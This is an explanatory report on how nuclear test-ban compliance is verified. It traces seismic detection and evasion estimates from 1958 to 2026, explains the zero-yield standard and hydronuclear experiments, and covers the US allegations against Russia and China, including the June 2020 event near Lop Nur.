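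Edward Teller, a leading promoter of nuclear weapons development, complained, not quite fairly, that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion. In a secret appendix, *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, Brown and Bethe had suggested that a tester might make 10 kt look like 1 kt by choosing the right ground or digging a large chamber. They thought it would be harder to make 50 kt look like 5 kt. The loose material that muffles an explosion lies near the surface, but a larger device must be buried deeper, where it might be impossible to dig a big enough cavern.

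American, British and Soviet delegations met in Geneva in July and August 1958 as the Conference of Experts. They accepted only one seismic method for telling explosions from earthquakes, which was to check the direction of the first ground motion. This works only if stations clearly record the start of the wave, so the number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify.

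The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Harold Brown and Richard Latter, Albert's brother, calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan, and this system became known as the Geneva system.

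The experts expected the system to locate these events to within about five miles, according to a CIA article. Some earthquakes would still need an inspection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quoted the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions.

### The revision of 1959

New American tests soon cast doubt on these numbers. In October 1958, the Hardtack II series in Nevada included eight underground explosions, two of which, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt), gave useful seismic records. American seismologists judged from these records that the best Rainier stations had given unusually large readings, and lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also concluded that the first motion had to be three times as large as the noise, rather than twice. In the State Department's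 *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American delegation, called the new data considerably more reliable than Rainier's.

In January 1959, the United States told the Soviet Union that the Geneva system would identify 90 percent of events only at about 20 kt, four times the original figure. It also said that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes as expected would resemble an explosion of a given yield. The correction to Rainier's magnitude explains little of that increase, because a drop of 0.19 magnitude units raises the number of earthquakes by only about half.

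Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions. By the early 1970s, the number had turned out to be about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several sources. Romney assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4 worldwide, but later counts were about 7,500. He also expected a dense network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but the later figure was 3 to 3.5.

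Soviet scientists reasonably objected that the Americans had calculated magnitudes for Logan and Blanca that were too low. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from an explosion, a layer in the upper mantle spreads the waves out, creating a "shadow zone" of weak signals. The Americans included readings from this zone in their averages, which lowered the magnitudes. The formula Romney apparently used gives Blanca a magnitude of 4.75, while a formula fitted to many more Nevada tests by 1981 gives 4.96, which suggests that the Soviet scientists were at least partly right.

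### Latter's 20 kt and 100 kt

Latter's theory of decoupling appeared while the two sides were arguing over Hardtack. By March 1960, he had concluded that a tester could hide a 100 kt explosion from the Geneva system in a cavity built for the purpose, or a 20 kt explosion in a cavity that would fully decouple only 1 or 2 kt. He added that cavities of the smaller size already existed.

With a decoupling factor of 300, a 100 kt explosion in a cavity would look like a coupled explosion of about 330 tonnes in Nevada tuff, far below 5 kt. Latter relied on construction engineers who said such a cavity could be built.

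Latter based his second conclusion on the Cowboy experiments. One 1,000-pound charge was about 15 times the limit for full decoupling, yet the decoupling factor fell only from 120 to 30. Latter converted that factor of 30 to about 75 relative to a coupled explosion in tuff. If the same held for 20 kt in a cavity loaded to 10 to 20 times the limit, the signal would match that of a coupled explosion of about 270 tonnes. The arithmetic is sound, but the Soviet test at Azgir in 1976 had a factor of at most 15 in a cavity loaded to only three or four times the limit. At that factor, the signal from 20 kt would match that of a coupled explosion of at least 1.3 kt.

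Other American scientists were less confident. Richards and Zavales report that Berkner's panel expected a cavity to reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the surrounding rock. Bethe and Latter presented the theory in Geneva in late 1959. The Soviet experts there eventually accepted the physics but said nobody had shown that decoupling would work in practice.

### The magnitude limit of 1960

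On 11 February 1960, Eisenhower proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and the parts of space that could be controlled, and on underground tests "which can be monitored" (Eisenhower 1960, *The President's News Conference*). In Geneva, his negotiators proposed an underground limit at magnitude 4.75, which they took to mean a coupled explosion of 19 or 20 kt, close to the revised threshold of the Geneva system. Joint research would allow the parties to lower the limit later. Inspectors would visit the sites of perhaps 30 percent of unidentified events, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union.

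The two sides disputed what yield matched a given magnitude, and this mattered more than either knew. The negotiators' instructions, in the State Department records, described the plan as a way to agree despite that dispute.

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| Apparently used by Romney in 1959: 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y | 19 kt |
| Nevada, reported in 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | about 10 kt |
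| Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, reported in 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | 2.5 kt |

The limit would have let the United States test at about four times the yield allowed at the main Soviet site. An early sign of this difference came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirghizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5 kt explosion under Rainier conditions. Latter rejected the report because it lacked confirming details.

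Read literally, the magnitude limit would also have allowed a test of any yield to be decoupled in a cavity, provided the signal stayed below 4.75. Asked about the "big hole" theory at the news conference, Eisenhower replied that a tester could not conceal very large explosions, "not practically, and certainly not periodically".

In March, the Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 limit but asked for a moratorium on smaller tests and offered no quota of inspections. The two sides never resolved these differences. An American paper in the State Department records warned that even after more research, explosions below some yield would still look like earthquakes, and that whether to accept the risk of evasion would then be a "purely political decision".

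### The treaty of 1963

Research over the next three years gave mixed results. In December 1961, the United States fired Gnome, a coupled 3 kt explosion in salt in New Mexico. The Cowboy results had led researchers to expect a signal about two and a half times weaker than in tuff. Its seismic waves were instead much stronger than those of Logan, a 5 kt test in tuff, which undermined Latter's claim that salt by itself muffled an explosion.

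But seismologists located Gnome badly. They estimated its depth at about 130 km, which would have marked it as an earthquake, when the device was about 350 m down. The site also lay outside the 200 square kilometres that a Soviet proposal would have let inspectors search. That is almost exactly the area of a circle with a five-mile radius, so the location accuracy promised in 1958 looked doubtful.

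More encouragingly, better earthquake counts led researchers to cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. In 1962, a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze estimated that the network in a new Western draft treaty could detect tests as small as 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff and 10 to 20 kt in alluvium, a loose sediment that muffles explosions. In March 1963, Romney told Congress that the detection limits of the network then under consideration were about 1 kt for most tests in granite, 2 to 6 kt in tuff, and 20 kt in alluvium. He added that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of 200.

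By then, the main dispute was how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow each year. Kennedy wanted 8 to 10, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. Doubts about seismology made it harder for Kennedy to accept fewer, and a comprehensive ban appeared to lack enough support in the Senate anyway. The 1963 treaty therefore left underground testing legal, and countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

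Richards and Zavales argue that seismologists had reached the capability the United States wanted by the late 1960s, without building the Geneva system. They estimate that the system would have been about ten times better than required. Their evidence is strong for coupled tests, but it does not prove that the same network would have detected a carefully decoupled test.

### Estimates since 1988

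In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment assessed coupled and evasive tests separately. It concluded that stations outside the Soviet Union could detect coupled explosions below 1 kt and identify those of about 1 kt, and that nobody could credibly hide a test above 10 kt. Most experts thought that a good network inside the country could monitor tests down to about 5 kt against evasion if the treaty also restricted large chemical explosions, though individual opinions ranged from 1 to 10 kt. The office found no convincing evidence that a network could identify decoupled tests below 1 or 2 kt.

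The planners of the IMS in the 1990s aimed to monitor tests down to about 1 kt, although they never made this a formal requirement. They based the goal mostly on experience with waves recorded at great distances. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences calculated that the completed primary network would detect coupled tests of 30 to 60 tonnes in most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa. It concluded that nobody could reliably hide a decoupled test above 1 or 2 kt, and rejected claims that evaders could hide 20 or even 50 kt. With a decoupling factor of 70, explosions of those sizes would still look like coupled ones of about 290 and 710 tonnes.

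The 2012 assessment lowered the limit for evasive tests to below 1 kt. The lowest recent figure for a coupled test comes from a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The report says that recordings of past explosions at known test sites may let the IMS detect new ones "down to a few tons" or less. The CTBTO, however, gave a figure of about 500 tonnes in February 2026.

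In the table below, the coupled column gives the smallest explosion each network was expected to detect or identify, and the evasive column gives the largest test an evader might hide.

| Date | Source | Network assumed | Coupled test | Evasive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | Bethe's panel | 24 stations in the Soviet Union | 1 to 2 kt | About 10 kt |
| August 1958 | Conference of Experts | Geneva system | 5 kt | No estimate |
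| January 1959 | US government | Geneva system | 20 kt | No estimate |
| March 1960 | Latter | Geneva system | No estimate | 20 kt in a small cavity, 100 kt in a full-sized one |
| 1962 | Nitze's panel | Network in the Western draft treaty | 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff | No estimate |
| March 1963 | Romney | Network under US consideration | 1 kt in granite, 2 to 6 kt in tuff | Factor of 200, no yield given |
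| 1988 | Office of Technology Assessment | Outside stations for coupled tests, inside stations for evasive ones | Below 1 kt | About 5 kt |
| 1990s | IMS planners | Planned IMS | About 1 kt | No estimate |
| 2002 | National Academy of Sciences | Complete IMS primary network | 30 to 60 tonnes in most of Eurasia | 1 to 2 kt |
| 2012 | National Research Council | 38 IMS primary stations for coupled tests, regional monitoring for evasive ones | 220 to 560 tonnes worldwide | Below 1 kt |
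| 2020 | Péczeli and Goodwin | IMS with earlier recordings of the site | A few tonnes | No estimate |
| 2026 | CTBTO | IMS, 307 of 337 facilities certified | About 500 tonnes | No estimate |

The early figures for coupled tests mostly describe identification, while those from 2002 and 2012 describe detection. The improvement is therefore somewhat smaller than the fall from 5 kt to a few hundred tonnes suggests.

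### Why the estimates fell

A rough calculation shows how Latter's 100 kt fell to 1 or 2 kt. Replacing his decoupling factor of 300 with the measured 70 reduces 100 kt to about 23 kt. Lowering the largest signal that would escape notice from 330 tonnes to 100 reduces it further, to 7 kt. The rest of the drop comes from the difficulty of digging the cavity, containing the gas and keeping the work secret. The first step is the least certain, because Latter compared salt with tuff, while the later factor compares salt with salt.

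The largest signal that could go undetected became smaller partly because networks added stations closer to the areas they monitor. The best evidence comes from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where Western seismologists had found most of the 340 underground tests from distant recordings. When archives from Central Asia opened after the Soviet Union broke up, researchers found 26 more, most of them below 1 kt.

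Higher frequencies help reveal small explosions, which produce relatively more of them than large earthquakes do. In one Norwegian recording, an explosion of about half a kiloton in Kazakhstan followed a large Soviet earthquake by about a minute. The low-frequency record showed only the earthquake, but filtering for higher frequencies revealed the explosion. Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies, where the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that it reduces the seismic signal by a factor of only 7 to 10.

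Better data processing allows the same stations to detect smaller tests. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences still described comparison with earlier recordings as a specialised technique that few people used. Péczeli and Goodwin's estimate depends on this technique. The academy also calculated that continuous analysis of the auxiliary stations' data would lower the detection threshold in Europe, Asia and northern Africa by about 0.25 magnitude units, which would cut the smallest detectable yield by almost half without new stations.

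Views of what a tester could build also changed, partly through experience. In September 1962, American researchers planned a cavity for a 100-ton test, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965, they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could secretly build a cavity strong enough for a 10 kt test, a tenth of the yield that Latter's engineers had thought feasible.

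### Why figures from the same period disagree

Some official figures differ only because of the formula used to convert magnitude to yield. The National Research Council gives the worldwide threshold of magnitude 3.8 as 135 to 250 tonnes in one place and 220 to 560 tonnes in another. The lower range matches two formulas for regions that transmit waves efficiently, one with a slope of 0.75 and one with a slope of 1. The higher range uses only a slope of 1 but includes regions like Nevada.

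Other differences come from the network. The estimated detection threshold for Eurasia rose from 30–60 tonnes in 2002 to 90–220 tonnes in 2012, partly because the estimates assumed different numbers of stations. The 2002 estimate was a forecast for all 50 primary stations, while the 2012 estimate described the 38 that were sending data in late 2007. The council expected the missing stations to lower the threshold in Asia by 0.1 to 0.2 magnitude units. Most of the remaining gap comes from the inclusion of regions that transmit seismic waves poorly.

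The 2012 evasion limit also depends on which stations are included. It assumes that the tester accepts at most a 10 percent chance of detection, which means staying a factor of about 2.5 below the usual threshold, where the chance of detection is 90 percent. The council's threshold of 20 tonnes for regional monitoring therefore gives a largest safe signal equivalent to 8 tonnes, and a decoupling factor of 70 raises the hidden test to about 560 tonnes. For the primary stations alone, the threshold is 90 to 220 tonnes, and the same calculation gives 2.5 to 6 kt. The claim that an evader must stay below 1 kt is therefore much stronger where good regional stations operate.

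The CTBTO's figure of 500 tonnes is probably higher than independent figures partly because it covers the whole world and partly because it refers to identifying explosions rather than just detecting them. Liang quotes the CTBTO as saying that the IMS can detect explosions of this size, but on its website the CTBTO says the system is "capable of identifying" them. The CTBTO also reports there that the system detected two events "far below that level", so 500 tonnes cannot be the smallest explosion it can detect.

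A rule of thumb from the National Academy of Sciences supports this reading. For distant recordings, the identification threshold is about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold. Adding half a unit to the detection threshold of 3.4 for Eurasia gives 3.9, which corresponds to about 280 to 710 tonnes depending on the region. That range includes the CTBTO's figure.

Independent specialists can choose one well-studied place and use every station near it. Comparing new recordings with earlier ones can lower a threshold about tenfold, which would reduce the threshold for regional monitoring from 20 tonnes to about 2. This makes the figure of a few tonnes plausible at a known test site with good nearby stations, but not at a new site.

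### Whether 70 kt can look like 1 kt

The National Research Council rejects the claim that a 70 kt test can look like a 1 kt test and so escape detection, calling it "doubly false". The claim depends on applying the decoupling factor from the Sterling test to a yield 184 times larger than Sterling's.

The first error is to assume that a tester could fully decouple 70 kt. By the usual scaling, this would need a salt cavity about 206 m across at a depth of 1 km. Its volume would be some 4.5 million cubic metres, about 21 times that of the Azgir cavity, which was too small to fully decouple 8 to 10 kt. Dissolving the salt would take about 32 million cubic metres of water. Making the cavity with a nuclear explosion would take roughly 1,000 to 1,400 kt, which would be detected worldwide. In a smaller cavity, the decoupling factor would fall far below 70.

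The second error is to assume that a signal equivalent to 1 kt would go unnoticed. A coupled 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 4.05 to 4.45, above the 2007 worldwide detection threshold of 3.8. In Europe and most of Asia, its waves would be 4 to 11 times as strong as needed for detection there. The explosion would also be twice the size that the CTBTO says it can identify. This assumption would have seemed more reasonable in 1963, when Romney put the limit at 1 kt in granite and higher in softer rock.

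## Tests too small for seismic networks

A tester who can accept a very small yield does not need a cavity, because the explosion shakes the ground too little for distant stations to detect. The yield that can escape detection varies by location. The National Research Council calculates that, with the IMS primary stations operating in 2007, a coupled test of 35 to 90 tonnes in Asia, Europe or North Africa had on average a 90 percent chance of going undetected. At Novaya Zemlya, the corresponding yield was only a few tonnes. Weapons laboratories also run experiments that release far less nuclear energy than such tests, and the longest-running disputes about compliance with the test ban concern those experiments.

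### Subcritical and hydronuclear experiments

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the chain reaction dies out and the material is subcritical. If each split causes more than one, the reaction grows and the material is supercritical. The zero-yield standard allows subcritical experiments but prohibits any that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

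In a subcritical experiment, researchers use chemical explosives to put plutonium under high pressure, but the chain reaction always dies out. The United States held 28 of these experiments in Nevada between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. A few nuclei do split, so a "zero yield" experiment can still release some nuclear energy.

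In a hydronuclear experiment, the chain reaction briefly sustains itself but releases very little energy. The United States has historically set the upper limit at the equivalent of 2 kg of TNT. That much energy comes from splitting about 0.12 milligrams of uranium or plutonium, a ten-millionth of the amount that split in the Nagasaki bomb. Russia has used a limit equivalent to 100 kg of TNT. Under another definition, the nuclear yield must not exceed the energy of the chemical explosive in the device.

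"Very low-yield test" is a looser term. The National Research Council uses it for yields up to about 1 tonne, a range that includes hydronuclear experiments, while Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association uses it for anything below 10 tonnes.

| Experiment | Chain reaction | Nuclear energy released (TNT equivalent) | Under the zero-yield standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | Dies out | Negligible | Permitted |
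| Hydronuclear | Sustains itself briefly | Up to 2 kg (US usage) or 100 kg (Russian usage) | Banned |
| Very low-yield | Sustains itself | Up to about 1 tonne | Banned |

Both superpowers once held that hydronuclear experiments were not nuclear tests. American laboratories carried out 46 of them during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, mainly to check whether an accident that set off a warhead's chemical explosive at one point could cause a nuclear explosion. The yield limit was about half a kilogram, and Eisenhower ruled that such experiments were not weapon tests. Soviet and Russian scientists carried out about 90 up to 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed anything below 1 tonne as a laboratory experiment and left it out of the catalogue of Soviet tests.

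### Why the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion

Article I of the CTBT, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty gives no technical definition of an explosion. One would have been awkward, because a yield limit in kilograms would have permitted every test below it, and a ban on all releases of nuclear energy would have covered power reactors and laboratory fusion research. The US State Department's analysis of the treaty lists both as permitted, along with subcritical experiments.

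The negotiators relied instead on a shared understanding, which they set out in public statements. The magazine Arms Control Today traces the zero-yield standard to a proposal by President Clinton in August 1995. In March 1996 China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty would ban test explosions "without any threshold". The State Department later collected statements by all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and concluded that they had agreed on zero yield.

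The five also declared in September 2016 that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This matters because countries that have signed a treaty must respect its purpose even before it takes effect, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) explains.

American officials have since questioned whether Russia and China share this understanding. In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said the two countries had weakened a joint statement that would have affirmed a uniform reading of zero yield. Christopher Ford, who was an assistant secretary of state in 2019, quotes the remark in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026). In 2012 the National Research Council had already noted a dispute over whether Russia considered tests of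 up to 100 kg compatible with the treaty.

### Why seismic stations cannot verify zero yield

Every seismic network has a detection threshold above zero, so none can show that a country has conducted no tests below it. The formula for small explosions in regions that transmit seismic waves efficiently gives a magnitude of about 1.5 for a coupled explosion of 1 tonne and about 0.5 for one of 100 kg. Even at Novaya Zemlya, the detection threshold in the 2012 assessment was at least 5 tonnes, 50 times the Russian hydronuclear limit of 100 kg.

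Better stations would not solve the problem, because permitted experiments also use chemical explosives. If a hydronuclear experiment releases as much nuclear energy as chemical energy, the total doubles, which raises the magnitude by at most about 0.3. A station close enough to record the event would still have trouble telling it from a permitted experiment with a little more explosive.

The experimenters can also contain the explosion in a steel vessel. The Soviet Union used vessels called Kolbas, designed for a total energy of up to 50 kg of TNT. The National Research Council judges that remote monitors would probably detect nothing from a hydronuclear test in a suitable vessel, and that the test might be indistinguishable from a subcritical experiment even with constant on-site monitoring. Human sources or intercepted messages might still expose it, but other governments could find such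 evidence hard to check.

### The allegations against Russia

In June 2019, American intelligence officials made public a conclusion that Russia was conducting very low-yield nuclear tests. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* attributes the conclusion to the intelligence community "or a portion of it", which leaves open how widely the agencies agreed. The State Department included the charge in its annual reports on compliance with arms control agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 report as a whole for offering little evidence.

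The charge was first made under President Biden's predecessor. The first compliance report published under Biden, which covered 2020, also found that Russia had continued activities inconsistent with zero yield, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Rusten (February 2026) expected the forthcoming 2026 report to contain more specific allegations about China.

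Russia says it has kept to its testing moratorium and will continue to as long as the United States does. President Putin's spokesman repeated the commitment in late 2025. Kommersant reports that Russian authorities also blame Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force. But Russia's promise not to test addresses the American charge only if hydronuclear experiments count as tests. Under Mikhailov's old classification they did not, so a Russian official could deny testing in good faith while such experiments went on.

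The public evidence cannot settle whether the allegation against Russia is true. Russia has acknowledged experiments at Novaya Zemlya that it calls non-explosive, perhaps six a year on average according to statements from the 2000s. The National Research Council thought it conceivable that some of these had produced yields below 1 tonne, but found no physical way to tell without access to the site. Russia's long experience with hydronuclear work makes the allegation plausible. Kimball noted in October 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed it.

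### American statements since October 2025

In late October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some listeners thought the order meant nuclear explosions, and others thought it meant missile flights. Within days, the energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to prepare options for resuming testing.

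Later US statements pointed towards small explosions. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said Trump was prepared to resume testing because of violations by Russia and China (The Washington Times, 2026). His deputy for arms control, Christopher Yeaw, said the United States did not plan to return to huge atmospheric explosions but would not keep strictly to zero yield if others did not (RFE/RL). In late March DiNanno was "still assessing" (Salem, 2026, *State Department arms control head*).

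The president's directive on testing appears to remain active. Kimball reports that, in an internal planning document from February 2026, NNSA plans to carry it out before the end of 2028. The Energy Department and the directors of its weapons laboratories have estimated that a limited test, meant mainly as a signal, would take 6 to 10 months to prepare, and that a fully instrumented one could take two to three years. Kimball thinks a hydronuclear test could take place in the underground laboratory in Nevada where the United States conducts subcritical experiments.

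### What small tests are worth

The National Research Council described what countries could plausibly learn from tests in each range of yield. In the summary below, the gains at larger yields are in addition to those at smaller ones, and experienced countries could also achieve everything listed for inexperienced ones.

| Yield | Chance of staying hidden | Country with little testing experience | Country with much testing experience |
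|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | Permitted | Data on materials, simple and inefficient fission weapons | Limited insights into more advanced weapons |
| Below 1 tonne | Likely | Practice and confidence with weapons experiments | Safety tests, checks on some simple designs and computer codes |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | Depends strongly on location | Safety tests, modest improvements to simple weapons | Development of low-yield weapons |
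| 100 tonnes to 1 kt | Poor without evasion, better with it | Improved fission weapons | Full tests of compact weapons up to 1 kt, checks on some untested designs |
| 1 to 10 kt | Unlikely | First steps towards more advanced weapons | Development of some low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kt | None | Eventual development of thermonuclear weapons | New types of thermonuclear weapons |

The council could not identify any significant advantage from tests below 1 tonne. A country without testing experience would use up scarce plutonium or enriched uranium on them, and if it had enough of that material, it could confidently build a simple fission weapon without testing. The council found that Russia might gain something in maintaining or modernising its arsenal, because Soviet designers had relied on such experiments far more than American designers had. It was unclear how China would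 use such tests, given its apparent lack of experience with them.

Ford disagrees, arguing that even tests with extremely small yields may provide useful knowledge, and that the United States has gone without this knowledge for decades while its rivals apparently have not. Since 2024 he has publicly urged Washington to allow itself small tests of the kind it attributes to Russia. Yeaw has called it an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States to abstain while its adversaries test.

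Neither man names a specific capability that a rival has gained, although the evidence for one might be secret. To justify answering in kind, they would also have to show that the United States would benefit, because a test that helps Russia might not help the United States. In 2009, the heads of the American weapons laboratories told the council's committee that hydronuclear experiments were not among their highest priorities and that they would rather spend the money on modelling and permitted experiments. Kimball reports that, since Trump's announcement, the heads of NNSA and US Strategic Command have seen no technical need for explosive testing. The stronger argument for American tests is therefore their value in bargaining. Ford says the United States should continue them until the other countries show that they have stopped theirs.

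An experienced country could use tests with yields between about 1 tonne and several hundred tonnes to develop low-yield weapons, and could hide some of them in places with poor monitoring. The council thought Russia might use evasive testing to develop new battlefield weapons, which would matter more to its neighbours than to the United States. It added that Russia could almost certainly field such weapons without testing by using old designs.

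### Effective verification

Monitoring can't detect every treaty violation, so governments often ask only for effective verification. Monitoring meets this standard if it detects any militarily significant violation early enough for the other parties to respond and deny the violator the benefit, even if it misses some lesser violations.

By this standard, the test ban does well against the most dangerous violations. The council concluded that Russia and China would be unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their test experience without several multi-kiloton tests, which American monitoring and a completed IMS would probably detect. Needing several tests also makes a violation harder to hide. If a tester has a 90 percent chance of hiding each explosion, and the chances are independent, it has only a 73 percent chance of hiding three.

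There would probably also be time to respond, because a country needs years to turn test results into deployed weapons. The council found it highly likely that the United States could counter the threats from small hidden tests without resuming its own testing.

Critics answer that undetectable cheating still favours the cheater. A government that secretly runs small tests can gain knowledge that governments obeying the ban forgo, and it goes unpunished. Small gains might add up over decades. The standard also requires officials to decide in advance which violations would be significant, and they may misjudge what a rival could do with results they never see. According to a summary of the National Research Council's 2012 report, fear of undetected low-yield or concealed tests played a role in the American decision not to ratify the treaty in 1999.

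The objection is sound, but it does not show that countries would be safer without the ban. A government willing to test in secret could do so with or without a treaty, and without one it could also test openly at full yield and gain far more. The objection is strongest for yields from 1 to several hundred tonnes, where a violation might be both useful and hard to detect. Below 1 tonne, a cheater still gains an advantage, but probably a small one.

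### Ways to check small experiments

The simplest way to check for tests too small for seismic networks to detect is to visit the test sites. In October 2026, American and Chinese officials were holding preliminary talks on reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, which the Trump administration was pushing for, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that China raised the idea first and that the two sides discussed visits to weapons laboratories. The Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) adds that the Americans were also willing to discuss test sites, but that China still refused talks that might limit its arsenal.

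The National Research Council found that openness at test sites could ease concern about yields up to about 1 tonne, which are too small for seismic monitoring. Visitors can see what a tunnel contains, but not what happened there the month before. The value of visits would depend on how often they took place, where visitors could go and what instruments they could bring.

Instruments beside permitted experiments could test the zero-yield standard directly instead of relying on ground motion. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. The detectors would measure neutrons, which multiply if the chain reaction sustains itself and stay few if it dies out. Rusten reports that American national laboratories have studied methods for possible use in Nevada. Such monitoring would cover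 only the experiments that a host declared, and the host would need assurance that the readings did not reveal weapon secrets.

For tests of several tonnes, Kimball proposes extra monitoring stations on or near the old test sites, run by the CTBTO or another independent body. How close stations can be to test sites is already in dispute. Newsday reports that, according to Yeaw, China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site.

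The nuclear powers could also agree in writing on what counts as an explosion. The State Department's wording (a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction) would provide a clear criterion for interpreting neutron measurements. It would also prevent a country from calling a hydronuclear test a laboratory experiment. Rusten recommends that the United States, Russia and China confirm the zero-yield standard and have their laboratories discuss how each applies it. If Ashley's account is right, an earlier attempt at a common statement has already met resistance. An agreed definition would make it clearer which tests are violations, but it would not help detect them.

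Formal talks on these issues had made little visible progress by mid-2026. In April Yeaw said Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals that covered nuclear testing. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed. In May Britain, France and the United States called for measures to improve the detection of tests "of any yield".

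A more radical remedy would be to drop the zero-yield standard and allow monitored tests below about 500 tonnes, the size the CTBTO says its network can identify. The limit would be closer to what seismologists can measure, and governments would have less reason to argue about experiments of a few kilograms. But monitors would need instruments close to each explosion, because they could not enforce the limit from seismic magnitude alone. A single magnitude limit, like the one the United States proposed in 1960, would allow larger tests in some regions than in others. A 7.5 kt test decoupled by a factor of 15 would also produce the same seismic signal as a 500-tonne test that was not decoupled.

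The Joint Verification Experiments of 1988 are a precedent for that kind of access. After years of argument over alleged Soviet cheating on the 150 kt limit, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The greater difficulty with a 500-tonne allowance is that, by the council's account, experienced countries could use it to develop low-yield weapons and check some untested designs, and newer nuclear powers could use it to improve their fission weapons. These gains are much larger than those the council expects from secret hydronuclear experiments, so the allowance would make the rule easier to enforce by legalising the more useful tests.

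## The event of 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur

The United States has published a seismic recording of a weak signal from 22 June 2020, which American officials attribute to a decoupled nuclear test at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. China denies that it conducted a test. The signal was about as small as stations in the region could be expected to detect, and independent seismologists cannot tell whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it.

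### The accusation and the replies

At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of using decoupling to hide them. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", but gave no yield for the June test. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its CTBT obligations.

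Robert Floyd of the CTBTO replied the same day that the IMS had detected no event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding. On 11 February, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

Christopher Yeaw gave the first technical details of the alleged test at the Hudson Institute in Washington on 17 February 2026. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. Later that day, the CTBTO reported that the IMS had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart on 22 June 2020, at 09:18 UTC (5:18 p.m. in Beijing). It said both were far below the 500-tonne level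 and that these data alone could not establish their cause.

Floyd's two statements are compatible, though he reported the two events only in the second. The first concerned events that looked like a nuclear test, and the CTBTO has never said that these two did. The network also normally needs three stations to list an event, so analysts may have had no reason to examine a weak signal at one station until someone told them when it occurred. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the reason for the later reporting unclear and suggests that the CTBTO may have been in contact with the United States.

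NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation that monitors nuclear tests, reported on 19 February that it had found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18 but could not "confirm or refute" the allegation. Four days later in Geneva, Yeaw was more cautious than before, calling the event "a probable explosion", according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

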